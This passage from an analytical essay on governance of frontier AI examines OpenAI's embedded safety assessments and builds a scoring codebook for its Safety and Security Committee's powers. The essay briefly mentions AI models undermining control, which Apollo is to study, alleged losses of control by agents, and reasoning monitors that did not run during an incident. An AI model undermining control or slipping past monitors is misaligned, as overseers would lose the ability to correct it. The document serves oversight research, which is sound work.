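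| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. Its staff can read models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can request more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions. But Transluce controls its report and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the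 refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also emphasises Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining control, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has tried to during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

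According to terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it about a problem only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules protect OpenAI against rumours, but they could also keep an employee's true account out of the report if no document supports it.

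Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, helping them find faults in training, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. This relationship makes Goodfire a poor choice for judging OpenAI's management, though its technical work may still be excellent.

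### Whether the assessors test OpenAI's commitments

thezvi welcomes the four assessments but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is largely right. Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good, which is a test of design. Apollo and METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI may have missed. None of them has agreed to take a finished launch and check whether the SAG, leadership and the SSC each did what the rules required.

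Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to showing how a developer makes safety decisions, because it would include information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run it for about eight weeks in early 2027, but the details are not final.

The access also falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be important evidence in an operating test, because employees often discuss a launch date or a worrying result on Slack before anyone writes a formal report. METR had proposed a broader study of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote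 that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there. According to thezvi, he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already made a public commitment. Balesni has a dispute with the company, but Transluce's account of its access supports his main point.

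OpenAI says embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet. It developed its rules with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the assessors' independence. It expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors were getting access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

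This explanation is partly persuasive. An outsider with full access to an AI company's systems would be a target for spies, a six-week pilot can reveal practical problems before anyone designs a permanent system, and approving staff for security reasons is normal. But security does not explain why no assessor is asked to check past launches against the framework. That check would mainly require old reports, minutes and emails, which are less dangerous to share than an unreleased model with advanced cyber abilities.

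OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, which is one of seven principles the company proposed in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is less suitable for a finding that managers ignored a committee, because nobody could exploit that finding and the delay would mainly protect the managers.

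ITPro reports that OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Those controls could include the company's decision process as well as its models, so the four agreements may cover only part of what it promised.

### How the assessors could inform the SSC

Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC, which will therefore get information that managers have not summarised first. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this raises the chance that the board learns the risks for itself. But the report will help only if the part-time members or their staff have time to study it.

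Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the SSC, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. Such a dispute could test the committee's effective power. Suppose managers refuse to show Transluce a set of evaluations, then hand it over when the committee tells them to. If this became public, outsiders would know of a case in which the committee overruled managers, and Transluce's promise to publish refusals makes that more likely. However, sharing evaluations is a much smaller concession than delaying a launch, so the case would be only modest evidence that the committee could halt one.

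The arrangement also makes the SSC harder to assess. Transluce may hesitate to criticise a committee that it depends on to settle disputes in its favour. None of the four assessors is assigned to judge whether the committee reads or acts on what it receives.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and thezvi describes the pledge as giving them employee-level access. It is too early to credit Anthropic with better oversight, because OpenAI's similar promise narrowed when the company wrote detailed terms. How much Anthropic's pledge improves oversight depends on who chooses the evaluators' staff, whether they can read internal messages, who can redact their reports, and whether the findings go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Receiving the findings would help the trustees most, since Anthropic may withhold some information from them.

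In October 2025, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. The review was an independent check of Anthropic's reasoning about its models and did not cover its board or trustees.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to testing how oversight works in practice. Version 2, from October 2024, committed the company to commissioning an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures, though not of whether its decisions were right. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still counted commitments to third-party audits among Anthropic's strengths. A published review with its findings would be stronger evidence than a commitment.

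### Proposals for audits of safety decisions

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that developers need an internal team to check risk management and report directly to the board. The team would be independent of senior managers and could also receive employees' complaints. At OpenAI, such a team could do the walkthrough and tell the SSC when managers had skipped a step or left out a result.

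Schuett calls this an obvious first step but admits that it might not be enough. The auditors would still be employees, so their independence would depend on who could dismiss them and set their pay. If OpenAI's chief executive could do either, the team would have the same problem as any engineer the SSC borrows from the company.

Aidan Homewood and colleagues, including Schuett, propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that an independent reviewer determine whether a company has followed its safety framework. They warn that such reviews could create security risks, cost money and damage the company's reputation, and think that practices from other industries can only partly reduce these problems. The risk to reputation could also make companies prefer lenient reviewers, especially if they choose and pay the reviewers themselves. In the dispute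 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would have had to decide what the framework meant before judging whether OpenAI had followed it.

The depth of an audit matters too. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, started the auditing institute AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four AI Assurance Levels, which run from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers could use such levels to compare reports that are all labeled "independent" but are based on very different access.

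*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 GovAI paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly and clear routes for escalating concerns. OpenAI's first agreements are much shorter. The paper presents its recommendations as a starting point and focuses on the monitoring, permissions and security of internal AI agents and on model alignment. An assessor could cover all of this well without learning whether a safety board can stop a launch.

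A review of the SSC would need a different client from a review of OpenAI's managers. If the committee hires the auditor and receives the report, the auditor has a reason to soften its criticism. The report could go to the nonprofit's full board instead, but nine of the eleven directors on that board are also directors of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would be better recipients, because they supervise the nonprofit and can act if the committee has failed. Their agreements with OpenAI do not clearly let them charge the nonprofit for such a review, so they might have to pay for it themselves or negotiate for it the next time OpenAI needs their consent.

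## Scoring one safety board, with numbers

As far as is publicly known, no attorney general has commissioned a review of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so an outsider has to score it from public documents, testimony and press reports. The scores below use evidence available by late November 2026. They illustrate a method and are not a published rating.

### A codebook with matching steps

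A codebook defines each score, so that two people with the same evidence should give the same score. *Parliamentary Oversight Assessment Tool* (Duri, 2022), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, is a useful starting point. Researchers score a parliament's legal powers and its practice separately, from 1 to 5, and give evidence for every score. They ignore laws that a government has only promised. They describe the effects of oversight in words without scoring them, so outcomes don't affect the scores.

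The tool was not designed for subtracting practice scores from legal scores. Its legal questions about whether oversight is a priority allow only scores of 1, 3 and 5, while most of the practice questions on that subject allow every score from 1 to 5. One practice question also measures activity, using the share of members who questioned the government in the past year. A similar measure for the SSC would raise the committee's score for asking questions even if managers never answered them.

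Each description in the SSC codebook applies to both the formal and practice scores. It completes the sentence "The documents entitle the committee to …" for the formal score and "When managers would prefer otherwise, the committee can get …" for the practice score.

| Score | Being told | Questioning | Delaying | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing before a launch | No answers | No hearing for a request to postpone | No hearing for a request to halt |
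| 1 | What managers choose to send | Answers that managers choose to give | A hearing for a request to postpone | A hearing for a request to halt |
| 2 | Whatever the company's directors receive | Data and written answers on request | A postponement until the committee finishes its review | A halt if the company's own rules already forbid the launch |
| 3 | Full test results before every launch decision | Direct access to the staff, models and records behind the answers | A postponement until managers report that they have met the committee's condition | A halt of any launch the committee judges unsafe |
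| 4 | Those results, and prompt notice of serious incidents in training and internal use | That access, and its own experts to check the answers | A postponement until the committee agrees that managers have met its condition | A halt of any launch, training run or internal use, and the withdrawal of models already on the market |

The codebook omits the power to remove the executive, which belongs to the boards above the committee.

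Formal scores count only documents in force, and an unpublished contract adds nothing until someone can read it. Practice gets two scores. The low score is the highest level public evidence supports, and the high score is the highest level the evidence does not contradict. Each event counts only under the act the committee performed.

### The committee's scores

The formal scores come from the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General.

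| Act | Formal | Clause | Practice | Main evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | 2 | Paragraph 10 | 1 to 3 | Leadership briefs the committee; its papers are secret | −1 to 1 |
| Questioning | 3 | Paragraph 13 | 2 to 3 | Launches often waited for data it had requested | 0 to 1 |
| Delaying | 3 | Paragraph 11 | 1 to 4 | Two formal requests, with no known resistance | −1 to 2 |
| Halting | 3 | Paragraph 11 | 0 to 4 | No publicly known halt or request for one | −1 to 3 |

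**Being told.** The committee's chair may see whatever the company's directors see, which earns a 2. In practice, the committee hears about releases beforehand because it conducts a final review of them. But the public cannot tell whether members get full results or a summary that managers have chosen. The committee's role in the Hugging Face review is evidence only that it knew about the attack afterwards.

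A practice score of 4 would require prompt notice of serious incidents. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Managers could not have promptly reported what they had not noticed, so the high score is 3. Practice may still go a little beyond the text. The text promises an observer's seat on the company's board only to the chair, but Paul Christiano has one too.

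**Questioning.** Paragraph 13 gives the nonprofit, not the SSC itself, access to the company's staff, research and models. But the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, so a 3 is reasonable. No public clause gives the SSC its own experts.

Zico Kolter testified that launches often waited for data. Managers are unlikely to have welcomed every one of those delays, so his testimony supports a practice score of at least 2. Bret Taylor testified that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research, which is evidence against a 4.

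**Delaying.** Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards, so a launch has to wait for them. The unpublished approval contract probably determines who judges whether the company has met a condition, so the formal score is 3. In practice, Kolter's two formal requests delayed launches. If managers wanted both delays, the committee has shown only that managers listen to it, and the practical score is 1. If they objected and had to wait until the committee was satisfied, the practical score is 4.

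**Halting.** The committee can halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds permit, but the public text does not clearly cover training, internal use or withdrawal, so the formal score is 3. The practice score is the least certain of the four because the committee may never have asked for a halt, or it may have privately ordered one of the training pauses of 2026.

The totals, out of 16, are:

- Formal power: 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11
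- Lowest practice total: 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4
- Highest practice total: 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14
- Gap: from 11 − 14 = −3 to 11 − 4 = 7

A positive gap means the committee can do less than its documents provide, and a negative gap means it can do more. The interval includes both positive and negative values. The midpoint of 2 is not a best estimate, because no evidence suggests that the middle of each range is more likely than its ends.

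The steps between scores are also unequal. Moving from 2 to 3 on halting means overriding the company's rules instead of enforcing them, which is probably a bigger change than moving from 0 to 1. Comparing scores within one row is therefore safer than comparing totals.

### Changing the assumptions

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) advises anyone who builds an index to recalculate it with different weights and treatments of missing data. If another reasonable choice changes a finding, the original choice may have produced it.

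Someone who treats unknowns as failure uses the lowest practice scores, while someone who treats them as compliance assumes that OpenAI honours every right, so each practice score equals its formal score. Halting counts twice in the last column, on the view that stopping a dangerous launch is the committee's most important power. This raises the formal total to 14 out of 20.

| Treatment of unknowns | Practice total | Gap | Practice total, halting doubled | Gap, halting doubled |
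|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| As compliance | 11 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| As a range | 4 to 14 | −3 to 7 | 4 to 18 | −4 to 10 |

A critic could use the first row to call the committee nearly powerless, and OpenAI could use the second row, based on the same evidence, to claim that practice matches the text. Not For Private Gain takes the second row's approach when it rates the SSC's unpublished approval right "presumed compliant", which sets the gap between text and practice at zero before anyone has looked at practice.

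Three conclusions hold in every version of the scoring. The committee has substantial formal power, at 69 percent of the maximum with equal weights and 70 percent with halting doubled. Its weakest formal right is the right to information. It has some influence in practice, since even the lowest total is above zero. Neither the claim that the committee is weaker in practice than on paper nor the claim that the two match holds in every version.

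One well-documented dispute would narrow the interval considerably. If emails showed that managers wanted to launch and the committee stopped them, the practice score for halting would be 3 or 4, and the gap would be between −3 and 4. If managers were asked to halt and launched anyway, the score would be 1, and the gap would be between 0 and 6.

Another weakness of totals is that a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, which the handbook calls compensability. A committee that learned of launches from the news but had full marks for the other three powers would score 12, one point more than the SSC, although it could not use those powers in time. An assessor should therefore publish the four scores beside the total.

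Rounding can also hide a gap between formal and practice scores. Duri averages the answers to related questions and rounds to a whole number, so scores of 2, 2 and 3 become 2. The SSC's formal average of 2.75 rounds to 3. A practice total of 10 would average 2.5 and also round to 3, so the one-point gap between the totals would disappear.

### When two coders disagree

Suppose two coders, A and B, score the SSC separately. Each gives twelve scores: four formal, four low and four high. They agree on eleven and differ on the formal power to delay, which A scores 3 and B scores 4.

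B relies on paragraph 9, which promises the SSC "an effective approval right". Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett similarly said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the agreement envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee, including control over safety procedures. A replies that paragraph 9 also ties the right to earlier practice, which did not require the committee's consent.

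The coders agree on 92 percent of the scores, but some of that agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each score. Here it is 0.24, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.89. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

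Plain kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same as one between 3 and 0. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, penalises larger differences more, so it suits a codebook with ordered levels. With a penalty proportional to the distance between scores, the coders' weighted kappa is 0.94. If B had given a 0 instead of a 4, plain kappa would still be 0.89, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.82.

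Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, recommends relying on coded data only if his alpha, a related measure, is at least 0.80. Twelve scores are too few for a firm judgment against such a threshold, because one more disagreement would lower the coders' plain kappa to about 0.78. The coders should first practise on invented committees or on boards at other companies, which would give them more scores to compare and expose unclear wording in the codebook.

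To resolve the disagreement, each coder should write down the clause and their reasoning before they talk, so they can see whether they differ about the facts, the text or the codebook. A and B differ about the text. When a clause supports two levels, coders should score the lower one and report the higher as an alternative. This is better than averaging A's and B's scores to 3.5, because no power in the codebook corresponds to 3.5. Under this rule, the formal score for delaying stays at 3, with a note that B's reading would raise the formal total to 12 and move the gap to between −2 and 8. The approval contract would settle which reading is correct.

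Coders can agree and still be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken source. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (roughly, "OpenAI adds a well-known AI campaigner to its board"), relays a TechCrunch report that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. Two coders who relied on that claim would both give a 4, although OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to the company's leadership.

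### Why Anthropic's Trust needs another indicator

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would get a formal score of about 3 out of 16 under the SSC's codebook. It would get about 1 for being told, because its known rights to advance notice do not include model releases, and 2 for questioning, because it may request information but the company can withhold some. It would get 0 for both delaying and halting. This total makes the Trust look almost powerless, although it can replace some of the directors who oversee Anthropic's chief executive.

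A body that elects directors needs an indicator for that power:

| Score | The body may choose and remove |
|---|---|
| 0 | No directors, and it gets no hearing for its candidates |
| 1 | No directors, but it gets a hearing for its candidates |
| 2 | A minority of directors |
| 3 | A majority, but at least one seat requires another body's consent |
| 4 | A majority, without anyone else's consent |

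The Trust's formal score is 3 or 4. Stokel-Walker's account, in which the trustees choose and remove four of seven directors, supports a 4. HeadTopics' account, in which a committee must approve the fourth director, supports a 3. Both accounts describe the same public prospectus, so a coder can settle the score by reading it.

Practice is harder to score because, although the Trust has appointed directors, nobody has publicly reported that it chose or removed one against the founders' wishes. The score for practice could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 4, which puts the gap between −1 and 3.

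Adding this score to the release scores would be meaningless. The SSC acts on a single launch, sometimes within days, whereas the Trust changes who sits on a board and must then wait for the new directors to act. The SSC would get a 0 for choosing directors, so the fair comparison for the Trust is the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which alone appoints the company's directors and would get a 4.

### Common errors and their signs

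An assessor can easily count one incident several times. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, they might lower the SSC's score for being told because it is not known to have been warned, for questioning because it apparently asked nothing, for delaying because the tests resumed, and for halting because nobody stopped them. Taking one point off each score would remove a quarter of the maximum total for a single event in which the committee's role is unknown. Assessors can spot this error by looking for the same event in more than one row of the evidence.

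Using one witness in several rows is a milder form of the problem. Kolter's testimony supports the low scores for both questioning and delaying. The two rows concern different events, but if his account proved wrong, each score could fall by a point, reducing the lowest practice total from 4 to 2.

Another error is to score outcomes instead of power. The number of incidents does not show whether the SSC could have stopped a test. That would be true even if a court accepted every claim about the agents in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which alleges dozens of losses of control and a failure to follow OpenAI's own internal policies. An assessor may want to mark down the nonprofit's committee because the suit names the nonprofit as a defendant. The *OpenAI Report Card* has this weakness because it covers the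 committee, which it says "technically exists on paper", under the same safety verdict as the attack and the closure of safety teams.

Good outcomes can mislead in the same way. Crediting the SSC with the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra would raise the low score for halting from 0 to 3 and cut the largest possible gap from 7 to 4, although no public source mentions the committee's part in the cancellation. The assessor can test for this error by imagining that the model had behaved differently while everyone's rights and actions stayed the same, because a score that would then change measures the outcome.

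Assessors can also read too much into silence. By mid-September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question about his views, according to Сизов. A critic might infer that he had nothing to say, and a defender that he was pressing managers in private, but confidentiality would explain his silence in either case. When the only evidence for a score is that nobody reported something, the entry should be a range. Christiano's appointment alone should not change a practice score, because he wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices.

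### A model statement of findings

A statement of findings needs a date because the scores can become outdated quickly. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. The statement should also keep the range next to the formal score so that people quote them together.

In this illustrative assessment from late November 2026, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee scores 11 out of 16 for formal power over model releases and between 4 and 14 for power in practice. The gap, which is the formal score minus the practical one, is therefore between −3 and 7, so public evidence does not establish whether the committee has less power than its documents give it, as much, or more. Those documents let it halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds permit. Its weakest formal right is to information,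 because its chair is entitled only to what the company's directors receive. The chair testified that two formal requests delayed launches, but no public document shows that managers opposed either delay, and no halt is publicly known. Giving the power to halt double weight does not change these findings, though one disputed clause could raise the formal score to 12. Treating unknowns as failure gives a gap of 7, and treating them as compliance gives a gap of 0, so either figure should be reported with its assumption. The three records that would narrow the range most are the approval contract, the launch dates managers wanted before each of the two requests, and everything the committee received before one recent launch. These scores do not measure the safety of OpenAI's models or the quality of the committee's judgement.
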